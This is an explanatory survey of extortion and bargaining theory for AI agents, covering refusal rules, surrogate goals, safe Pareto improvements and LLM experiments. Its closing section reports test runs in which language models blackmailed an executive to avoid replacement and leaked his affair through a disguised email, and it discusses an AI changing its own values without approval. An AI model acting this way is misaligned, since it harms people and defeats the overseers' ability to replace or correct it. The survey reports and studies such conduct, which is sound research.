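It also protects a player only against harm that would be the same whatever the player did, and the harm in extortion depends on how the target responds. In the game between the two programs, where the threatener can punish every refuser or spare known refusers, the coco value gives the threatener the full $1,000. The ROSE value gives it $500, the average of the $1,000 it gets when it commits to punishment first and the $0 it gets when the target commits to refusal first. Diffractor claims only that the ROSE value resists threats better than the coco value does.

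The choice of solution determines how often a target following Yudkowsky's rule would pay this threatener:

| Standard of fairness | Threatener's fair gain | Pay with a probability below |
|---|---|---|
| What it would gain without making threats | $0 | 1/3 |
| ROSE | $500 | 2/3 |
| Coco | $1,000 | No limit: always pay |

So anyone using the rule still has to decide how much threats should count. They make that decision when they define fairness, and their definition, like a baseline, is open to dispute.

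### What the rule requires

Theory may not single out one standard of fairness. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which bargaining norms a society could sustain most easily if people can break them at a cost. Depending on the assumptions about technology, the answer may be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money.

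Armstrong expects in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* that groups that bargain with one another will arrive at a rough average of their members' views. Agents that never communicate would have to predict that average. *Cooperative Oracles* extends Yudkowsky's idea to games with many players. It gives each player its own set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, without assuming that the players agree. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* calls the result of incompatible demands a bargaining failure, and safe Pareto improvements are meant to limit the damage.

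The other side must also believe that the agent will leave its answer to chance. *Probabilistic Negotiation* is a first-person account of trying this at work. The employee told his boss how likely he was to stay after each possible performance rating: 100% for the best, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll and declined his offer of a way to verify it. A commenter warned that the tactic could permanently damage trust in a workplace less used to calculating risks.

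Randomising is harder still against a blackmailer who can predict the target. If she can foresee the die roll as well as the target's policy, she will write only when the target is going to pay. The target then needs a source of randomness she can't predict. Without one, it does better to refuse every time, and it loses nothing by refusing if her predictions are perfect.

To use the formula, the target must also know the threatener's payoffs. Suppose carrying out the threat would cost the threatener $100, but the target thinks it would cost $500. The target would then pay a third of the time, when the true limit is about 9%, and the threatener would make an average profit of $267. Spiteful threateners, for whom *k* is negative, remain as hard to deter as before.

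Yudkowsky adds that the target must consider the other side's alternatives. Selling a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't deter them if they can buy the other half next door on the same terms. A proposer who can try again has a similar advantage. If she asks for $90, then asks for $50 if rejected, she averages about $72 against a responder who treats each demand separately.

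Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies responders who can't clearly see how much the other side is claiming. Conflict then sometimes occurs even when both sides know each other's preferences, and noisier information makes it more likely. If they bargain repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when both sides see the same evidence of what was claimed, but may be unable to when only the responder sees it. A target of acausal extortion would have even less information, since it has to work out both the demand and the threatener's payoffs by reasoning.

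Either side can try to gain an advantage by committing first. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder shouldn't be greedier and accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. Another replied that even a proposer who gave in completely would offer two thirds, which the responder would accept only 4/9 of the time. With $100 to divide, the responder would average about $30, less than the $50 from accepting an equal split. A different greedy rule could avoid this flaw, but a proposer who resists exploitation would treat it as an unfair demand.

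A proposer might also commit to offering $20 before hearing of the responder's policy. Under the rule, the responder still accepts just under 62.5% of the time, so the proposer gains nothing by committing early, but both lose if the commitment is already in place. Whether agents would learn to avoid such commitments depends on how they reason about one another. A statement of the rule in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a page on the blog Astral Codex Ten, acknowledges that the rule relies on theorems about decision theories like FDT and UDT that nobody yet has the framework to prove.

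## Threats that are carried out, and how surrogate goals would limit the harm

When a threat works, the target loses only what it concedes. In the example of the two programs, paying just transfers $1,000 from the target to the threatener, whereas carrying out the threat costs the target $10,000 and the threatener $500.

People who refuse threats, or accept unfair demands only sometimes, hope to make threats unprofitable. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are meant to reduce the harm when threats are carried out anyway.

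### Why rational agents might carry out threats

A threatener who only wants money gains nothing by threatening someone who is known to refuse such demands. But each side must act on its beliefs about the other, and reasonable beliefs can still lead to a threat being carried out.

One side may misjudge the other's resolve. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 50% chance that the target will pay, well above the one-third she needs. The target has met many bluffers and puts the chance that she will carry out the threat at 5%, below the 10% at which paying would make sense. She binds herself to carry out the threat and makes it, the target refuses, and both suffer the worst outcome.

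Private information can also lead to threats being carried out, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a carried-out threat would cost nine out of ten targets $1,000 and the tenth only $800. The threatener can't tell them apart, and carrying out a threat costs her $500. If she demands just under $800, every target pays, and she makes about $800 per target. If she demands just under $1,000, nine pay and one refuses, and she averages about $850 per target after her costs. She therefore makes the larger demand, knowing she will have to carry out one threat in ten. The tenth target can't prevent this by telling her the truth, because the other nine would say the same thing.

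The two sides may also make incompatible commitments, as in the commitment races described earlier. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies how to reduce future suffering, gives the example of two AI systems that want the same resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

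### Executed threats as a source of astronomical suffering

An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Tobias Baumann calls threats an important form of "agential" s-risk, one that an agent brings about on purpose. He gives no argument for this, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct.

A threatener has the most leverage when it threatens what the target most wants to avoid, which may be the death or suffering of other people if the target cares about them. Baumann imagines an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned what humans want. Another AI system trying to extort it might threaten to kill people, because few things violate human preferences more. A more powerful threatener could threaten more harm, and a larger threat may look more likely to work.

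Ordinary extortion supports parts of this argument, since kidnappers threaten what families and governments care about most and sometimes kill their hostages. The rest is conjecture, because nobody has observed an AI system able to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and nobody knows whether such systems would threaten one another with it or how often the targets would refuse. A much smaller threat might also work just as well and take fewer resources to carry out. The case for working on the problem therefore depends on how bad the outcome would be, not on any estimate of how likely it is.

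### The platinum sphere

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To protect herself, she adopts a *surrogate goal* that she cares about intensely, which is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. She hopes that Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, he only makes a harmless piece of metal.

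According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in 2017.

Alice should respond to threats as she did before, so she may still pay Bob to keep the sphere from existing. Suppose a target pays nine times out of ten, each payment is $1,000, and each threat carried out does $10,000 of damage. The target loses $1,900 per threat on average, but would lose only the $900 in payments if every threat were aimed at a surrogate goal. If each threat carried out did $1,000,000 of damage, the surrogate goal would reduce the average loss from $100,900 to $900. The benefit therefore grows with the threatened harm. But the threatener keeps the payments, and Baumann recognises that they could make a malicious agent more powerful.

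People can't easily choose to care about a platinum sphere. Baumann wonders whether some people's strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books work a little like surrogate goals, though he considers this debatable. He thinks AI systems are more realistic candidates, and researchers have since tried a version of the idea on language models.

### What would make a threatener choose the sphere

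The surrogate goal should not interfere with the agent's other aims. Platinum spheres of exactly that size hardly ever occur, so Alice can usually ignore them. She could also make the goal dormant, so that she minds a sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. But then she has to distinguish threats from offers, which raises the difficulties of choosing a baseline.

A threat against the surrogate goal should not also threaten the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a threat to kill her would target both. Even with an unrelated surrogate goal, Bob might put more pressure on her by threatening both to kill her and to make the sphere. Baumann suggests that Alice's dislike of the sphere should grow without limit as the sphere gets larger. Bob can then increase the pressure by threatening to make a larger sphere, so he has less reason to threaten her life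 as well.

Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. If he thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life, which leaves her no worse off than if she had never adopted the goal. But once she cares about it, she has a reason to keep this secret, because telling people invites threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it.

In a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out a conflict between making a surrogate goal credible and keeping it from interfering with the original goals. People infer what someone values mostly from what they do. Alice takes many precautions against death but never spends anything on preventing spheres, so her behaviour suggests that she cares only about her life. She could spend money on preventing spheres to prove she is sincere, but that money would do nothing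 for her original goals.

A threatener who can read or simulate an AI system might be able to check its goals directly. This would suit threats made without contact, because the threatener must already know a great deal about how the target reasons. The threatener would also have to discover which object the target had chosen for its surrogate goal, since the target couldn't communicate the choice.

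### Making threats no more attractive

Threatening the sphere should be about as attractive to Bob as threatening Alice's life. If it is much easier, he and others will threaten her more often, and if it is harder, he will threaten her life instead. A surrogate goal that makes extortion less profitable might also give threateners a reason to punish agents for adopting one. They would have to target the agent's original goal, because that is all the agent cares about when it decides whether to adopt a surrogate.

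Baumann contrasts surrogate goals with policies such as refusing every threat, which are openly hostile to threateners and might provoke the same kind of punishment. He suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for later refusing threats would target the surrogate goal.

If Alice knew exactly what each threat would cost Bob, she could make threatening the sphere slightly cheaper for him, and he would always choose that threat. But Bob's costs may be private. Suppose a threat against the original goal costs threateners between $400 and $600 to carry out, with every amount equally likely, and a threat against the surrogate costs $490. Only the 55% of threateners whose costs are above $490 will switch. A surrogate that costs $399 would attract all of them, but it would also make extortion cheaper. If the demand is $1,000, a threatener who would spend $500 on a threat against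 the original goal needs more than a third of targets to pay, but only about 29% if she threatens the $399 surrogate. The agent must choose between more threats and a higher chance that a threat is aimed at something it originally cared about.

How easy the surrogate is to threaten can also change. New mining technology could make platinum cheap, or other uses could make it scarce. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten whenever the original goal does, or even using a rule that picks different surrogates in different circumstances.

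Several agents with overlapping goals face another problem. Alice's relatives also want her to live. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob can pressure only one person by threatening to make one sphere, but he can pressure the whole family by threatening to kill Alice. He may then prefer to threaten her life. To avoid this, agents with similar original goals would need similar surrogates, and agents with different goals would need different ones. But each agent might gain by quietly choosing a rarer surrogate that attracts fewer threats. Baumann doesn't know how agents would coordinate on such a scheme, especially if they couldn't communicate.

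### Whether the new goal would last

Baumann reports that Yudkowsky considered a similar idea while looking for ways to keep an AI system from accidentally maximising what people most want to avoid. Yudkowsky rejected it because the modified system would not want to keep its new goal. Once Alice really cares about platinum spheres, she has the same reason to protect them as she had to protect her life. She could adopt a second surrogate to draw threats away from the first, and then a third. She might also stop caring about spheres so that nobody could threaten her with them.

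Dropping the first surrogate would put her life at risk, though adding more would not by itself do so. A threatener who expected her to drop that first surrogate might ignore the sphere and threaten her life from the start.

Baumann replies that Alice could also come to value keeping her modified goals. He admits that it isn't clear how to build this into an agent, since making further changes impossible would also rule out changes she might later have good reason to make. He says this answer may be unsatisfactory, but he doesn't think the problem is insurmountable.

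He also points out that an agent following UDT wouldn't need to change its goals. If the best policy were to take threats to make the sphere as seriously as threats to its life, it would do so without caring about spheres, much as it pays Omega. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection, but the agent must be able to stick to a policy that no longer looks worthwhile once a threat has arrived.

Baumann mentions an even more ambitious version, in which the surrogate goal is to prevent something excellent by the agent's original standards, so that carrying out the threat would do good. He considers this version especially brittle, because the agent must not let the new goal stop it from pursuing that excellent outcome in ordinary life.

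### Safe Pareto improvements

One outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it leaves nobody worse off. Two agents who expect a destructive conflict can often find such an improvement if they agree on what would otherwise happen. But they may not agree. In Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve, and then neither will want to toss a coin to decide who swerves.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looked for improvements that don't require any such agreement. They imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. The payoffs, with Aliceland's first, are:

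| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one. They then face a game like Chicken. If both make demands, war follows and each country loses 3.

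The countries can instead forbid their commissions to raise armies, and tell them to treat two unarmed demands as being as bad as war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one. The commissions now face the same game as before with new labels, so Oesterheld and Conitzer expect them to play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, both now make unarmed demands, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, each country gets what it would have got anyway.

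Let Π(Γ) be the outcome if the commissions play game Γ, and let *u* list the countries' payoffs. A modified game Γ′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) on Γ if

$$u(\Pi(\Gamma')) \ge u(\Pi(\Gamma))$$

for every country, with certainty. Neither country needs to estimate how likely war was. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the commissions: they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way.

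An SPI can be *unilateral*, meaning only one side gives its representative new instructions. In one of their examples, two robots share a resource, and the second robot guards it closely because the first would otherwise steal. The first robot's owner forbids it to steal and changes what it values, so that its remaining choice has the same structure as before. The second robot no longer needs to guard the resource, and both owners gain. Alice also adopts her surrogate goal on her own, but it is an SPI only if it leaves Bob no worse off as well.

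### Chicken with tokens

In the desert example, the countries gave their commissions false payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied commitments that people can verify afterwards. One method is a *token game*, in which each player writes down a token move, such as "dare" or "swerve", and both reveal their moves at the same time. The moves have no effect in themselves, but the players have committed to act in a certain way for each combination of tokens.

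*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a version of Chicken in which players can also pay each other. The second player has an extra option, to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player always does better by swerving than by conceding, so conceding never happens by default. The option still helps because conceding produces a total of 8, while the best total otherwise is 6.

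| Moves (first player, second player) | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What the players actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery between both daring and both swerving |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

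Every original payoff *v* becomes

$$0.5v + 2.5$$

This formula keeps the strategic structure of the game. For example, in both versions, if each player dares with a probability of one sixth, neither can gain by changing that probability. The players therefore have reason to expect the token game to go as the original would have, and neither ends up worse off in any of the four cases.

The token game still carries a risk of a real crash. When both players dare, the lottery must produce one with probability 5/12, or about 42%, to give each player −2. The players can't reduce this further by multiplying *v* by less than 0.5, because they can share at most 8, and a player who dares while the other swerves would then get less than the original 5.

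Payments can't help in this way if Chicken has no option to concede, because every outcome except a crash already produces the maximum total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players can still gain by selling a kind of reverse insurance to an outsider. If both tokens are "dare", both players swerve in reality, so no crash occurs, and they pay the outsider 24 between them. This leaves each with −9, the same as after a crash. An outsider who expects two dares once in 36 games should pay up to 2/3 for this contract, and the players split that sum whatever happens. But the players must be able to pay a penalty as bad as the crash, which may be impossible if the crash would kill them.

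### How often such improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player, with payoffs between 0 and 1. They checked which kinds of agreement allowed an SPI and how much the players' combined payoff rose on average.

| Kind of agreement | Games with an SPI | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
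| Give representatives different goals | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game in which players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments between players | 46.3% | 0.151 |

Payments make by far the largest difference, but many of the improvements they allow help only one player. These one-sided improvements occur in 33% of all the games, while both players gain in only about 13%. The calculations also assume that players can pay each other any amount without loss.

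Games with random payoffs don't resemble extortion, so these percentages don't estimate how many real threats an SPI could make less harmful. They are better evidence of which methods apply more widely. Giving representatives different goals, the method closest to a surrogate goal, works in the fewest games.

### Choosing among improvements

A game can have many SPIs, and the players may disagree about which to use. In the version of Chicken with the option to concede, the first player could propose adding 2 to their own payoff in every case and nothing to the second player's. Both this and adding 1 to each player's payoff are SPIs. If the players can't agree, they play the original game, with its −9. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments tend to make this disagreement harder to settle, because they let players argue over how to divide the gains. Agreements that give representatives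 different goals tend to be easier to settle.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant's owner and 1 to the other's, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. If each owner thinks the other's assistant will probably give way to a stubborn one, both send stubborn assistants and the meeting never happens.

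A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary program as its default and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it uses its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both used their defaults.
3. It looks up the improvement it would accept on that outcome, such as the third slot.
4. If the other program names the same improvement, both carry it out. Otherwise, both use their defaults.

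An owner loses nothing by adding this procedure to a stubborn program, as long as others don't treat the program worse because it renegotiates. But the two programs still have to specify the same improvement. In a more flexible version, each program specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be made better for one owner without making it worse for another.

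DiGiovanni and colleagues call an outcome *efficient* if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. They show that, under certain assumptions, players will choose programs that guarantee each player at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each player. The first player can safely add to its set every outcome that gives it at least 1 and gives the second player exactly 1. These additions give the second player no more than its worst efficient outcome would, so it has little reason to respond by becoming more demanding.

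The guarantee depends on several strong assumptions. The players know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. They are certain that nobody will punish them for using this kind of program or for adding these outcomes. When two programs seem equally good to a player, the player chooses the one that accepts more outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players don't always have a reason to accept improvements beyond the guaranteed minimum.

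In the extortion example, the two efficient outcomes are the one where nobody makes a threat and the one where the target pays. The threatener's lowest payoff across these outcomes is $0, and the target's is −$1,000. If the assumptions held, a refused threat would therefore cost the target at most $1,000 instead of $10,000, and the threatener would no longer lose $500. This would remove most of the harm from carrying out the threat, but could still leave the target as badly off as if it had paid.

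### What each side might change in advance

An SPI leaves nobody worse off if everyone behaves as they would have without it. But people who know that conflict will be less harmful may act differently beforehand. In the last example, the threatener loses nothing when a target refuses, so any chance of payment makes a threat worthwhile, whereas before she needed a third of her targets to pay. If she makes more than ten times as many threats as she would otherwise have carried out, a target that always refuses ends up worse off than without the SPI.

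The target's incentives change too. By her original standards, Alice loses nothing by refusing when Bob threatens to make a platinum sphere. So before she adopts the surrogate goal, she has a reason to make herself more stubborn when she adopts it. If Bob suspects she has done this, he may go back to threatening her life. Her promise to respond as she always did is hard to check, because it concerns what she would have done if nobody had thought of surrogate goals.

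Aliceland faces the same temptation in the desert dispute. If neither country can raise an army, demanding the desert gives Aliceland 1 more than refraining, whatever Bobbesia does. So Aliceland would gain by quietly appointing a more aggressive commission. If both countries did this, each would still get 1, and the result would be harmless as long as the agreement held. But an aggressive commission that later dealt with a country outside the agreement would be more likely to start a real war.

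The token version of Chicken is less open to this problem because the formula changes the players' real payoffs, not just the ones their representatives see. A player choosing how aggressive a representative to send therefore has the same reasons for caution as before. But the game becomes more attractive to join. If each player dares one time in six, its average value rises from about 2.7 to 3.8. A player who could get 3 by staying away would avoid the original game but join the token game, and would then face about a 1.2% chance of a crash. That player gains on average, but a bystander whom the crash would hurt does not. An SPI protects only the players, while concern about s-risks is largely about harm to others.

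DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, regards SPIs as an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, because they don't require agreement about what is fair. But he warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that are incompatible with SPIs, or weaken other parties' reasons to agree to them. An agent that has already bound itself to carry out its original threat, and to accept no substitute, can't join such an agreement later, even if both sides would gain.

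## Building AI systems that resist threats and do not make them

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models the surrogate goal of stopping threateners from burning their own money.

### Threats to burn money

The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that David, who owns a restaurant, buy a listing in its online directory. Each scenario came with three alternative threats:

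- An ordinary threat, such as spending a certain sum on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant.
- A surrogate threat to burn the same sum of the threatener's own money.
- A pointless threat to spend the money on something that matters to neither side, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the first two threats equally often and ignore the third.

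Early trials revealed two problems. Some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few pointless threats in their training text. If a character in a story demands $100 and threatens otherwise to bake nine extremely salty loaves, the target probably does care about the bread. A model that gives in to anything phrased as a threat is easy to exploit, because anyone can invent a threat.

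The researchers therefore told the models to ignore ineffective threats and to give in to highly effective ones. The results show how closely the models' responses under a surrogate goal can match a given pattern, but they do not show how the models would respond to threats without those instructions.

They compared four methods:

1. **One prompt.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to treat $1,000 burned like $1,000 spent on harming its user.
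2. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on example answers, so that it would give in to surrogate threats as often as it had given in to the matching ordinary ones.
3. **Three separate prompts.** The first asks whether a text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the second asks for a version with an ordinary threat instead. The third asks for a decision on that version.
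4. **Three prompts with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The third and fourth methods keep the steps separate because a model may be less likely to give in if its input shows that its user will not really be harmed. In the last step, the input contains only an ordinary threat. If the first two steps have worked, the model responds as it would have without a surrogate goal.

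### How well the responses matched

Oesterheld and colleagues asked for 20 answers to each threat. For each scenario, let *p* be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat, and *q* the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The error is the average of

$$(q-p)^2$$

over all the scenarios. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

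Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each probability. If *p* and *q* were both exactly 50%, their estimates would still have an average squared difference of 0.025 by chance, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted the squared difference expected from chance.

Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed closely by the three-prompt methods, while the single prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more capable GPT-4. The three-prompt results for GPT-3.5 are less reliable because the model refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

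A surrogate goal should not affect anything else the model does. To check this, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. They did not want a model to campaign against artists who burn banknotes, for example. Some scenarios used "threaten" to mean "endanger", as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there is no threat |
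|---|---|
| Three separate prompts | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| One prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| One prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not drop like this. The other methods had little or no effect on ability. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-prompt approach overall.

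The GPT versions date from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from 2024, so newer models may need less help to follow the single prompt, or may fail in other ways. The scenarios were simple, because the model could only give in or refuse. If David could also answer the rumours with an advertising campaign, it would be unclear what the equivalent response to burned money is.

The experiment did not test whether threateners would target the surrogate goal. If a system treats both kinds of threat the same, a threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the system slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But the system would then refuse more often when a threatener ignored the surrogate goal, and the threatener might harm the user as a result.

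The three-prompt method also needs a text to examine, but in acausal extortion the threat appears only in the target's own reasoning. The system would therefore have to recognise and translate its own thoughts.

### Extortion without a stated threat

Someone can also extort a learning system without making a threat it could detect. *Implicit extortion* describes a manipulator who does harm whenever the system fails to do what the manipulator wants, so the system learns to avoid the harm by complying.

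*Implicit extortion* gives a numerical example involving a system trained by *reinforcement learning*, which means it tries actions and repeats those that bring more reward. A manipulator asks the system for $100 every day. Whenever it doesn't pay, the manipulator spends $500 to cause it $150 of trouble, without ever mentioning a connection. The system learns that refusing costs more than paying, but it still refuses one day in ten because it keeps trying alternatives. Over ten days, the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500, for a profit of $400. The scheme is profitable if the system refuses on fewer than one day in six.

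Punishment is expensive at first, when the system rarely pays. The manipulator can avoid this expense by first rewarding payment, for example by sending back $20 for every $10 it receives. Once the system pays regularly, the manipulator can reduce the reward and begin to punish non-payment.

A policy of refusing threats doesn't help a target that fails to recognise them. A UDT agent refuses because it sees that being disposed to give in attracts demands. If it mistakes the threatened damage for an ordinary fact about the world, it has no reason to look for that connection. It may not learn the connection from experience either, because the harm from being known to give in can take longer to appear than the system takes to adjust its behaviour.

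Other ways of learning have the same weakness. An organisation can be manipulated if it drops a practice because it has always worked out badly, without knowing why. But an agent that never learned from unexplained patterns would miss many useful ones. Refusing for longer might help it distinguish manipulation from natural causes such as bad weather, because a manipulator who loses $500 a day has a reason to stop.

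The post offers no general remedy, but recommends considering who might manipulate a system and what leverage they have. It does not treat implicit extortion as a threat to humanity's survival, because every agent can use it and the effects should roughly balance out. A commenter was less sure, because if safe AI systems had to ignore long-term consequences and unsafe ones did not, the unsafe systems could gain influence at their expense.

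A comment on *Mechanism design for AI* points out that a planner who uses rewards and penalties to train agents to cooperate could just as easily train them to hand over protection money every day. The commenter expects agents that succeed in the real world to have some resistance to this, either built in or provided by law. But fines and corrections from developers also work through penalties. An agent that resisted all penalties would be hard to govern, so agents would need to distinguish legitimate penalties from extortion, which again requires a baseline.

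### Keeping safe Pareto improvements possible

The research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk is about what developers should do now so that later AI systems can still use safe Pareto improvements. It has three parts:

- Tests of current models, to find out when they recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out an SPI, overlook an SPI that would clearly help, or misunderstand what one is.
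- Research on when each side would want to agree to an SPI, and on how early decisions could prevent this. The results would go into a short case addressed to AI companies.
- Preparation for handing some of the research to AI systems. The Center has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material.

An SPI might leave much of a conflict in place and only make it less destructive, as one example in the agenda shows. Two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With an SPI, they make the same demands, but if the talks fail, each tries to seize control without the device.

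The Center wants developers to keep such options open where doing so takes little effort, and is not asking for far-reaching changes to training. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. But if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. In its agenda, the Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody can be consulted. It expects the added risk to be minimal, although the system would have to judge correctly both that nobody was available and that its new goal was harmless. The Center also makes a simpler suggestion, which is to include good explanations of SPIs in training data.

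The order of decisions may also matter. An agent that expects an SPI to protect it may become more stubborn, like Alice before she adopts her surrogate goal. It might demand 60% whether or not the other side joins the SPI, even though it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the other side would not join. Researchers have not settled whether other parties would accept an SPI with such an agent. If they would not, developers may need to introduce surrogate goals before their systems make any other bargaining commitments.

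The agenda also identifies a flaw in the more flexible renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues, which specify sets of acceptable outcomes. These programs offer the other side a fallback outcome no matter how aggressively it bargains, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional seems to solve the problem, but the Center has yet to confirm this. The Center warns that its own efforts could backfire by delaying commitments that would have supported an SPI.

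### Models that chose blackmail

AI systems can also make threats. In *Agentic misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put 16 language models in the role of Alex, an AI agent that reads and sends email at a fictional company. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a system that had opposing goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

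Many models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the replacement, although nobody had told them to. In a second version, Alex had no particular goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. These are some of the blackmail rates:

| Model | Conflicting goals and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
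| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

When Alex had no conflict of goals and did not face replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

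Anthropic had repeatedly adjusted the emails to make two Claude models misbehave. The emails also implied that nobody else could stop Kyle and that reasoning with him had failed. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". The rates therefore measure how often models chose blackmail when they saw no other way to succeed, not how often they would do so in ordinary use. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such cases outside tests.

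The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This suggests that the artificial setting may have lowered the rate of blackmail, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches a decision.

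A rule against making threats would not have prevented all the harm. In one run, a model made no demand of Kyle but emailed his wife about the affair, disguising the message as an automatic security alert.

### What developers have changed since

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have never used blackmail in this test. This is the company's own result, on a test it had already published. In a longer account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier failures to gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and included almost no tasks in which a model used tools to act on its own. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the models fell back on what they had learned from their original training text, including science fiction about AI.

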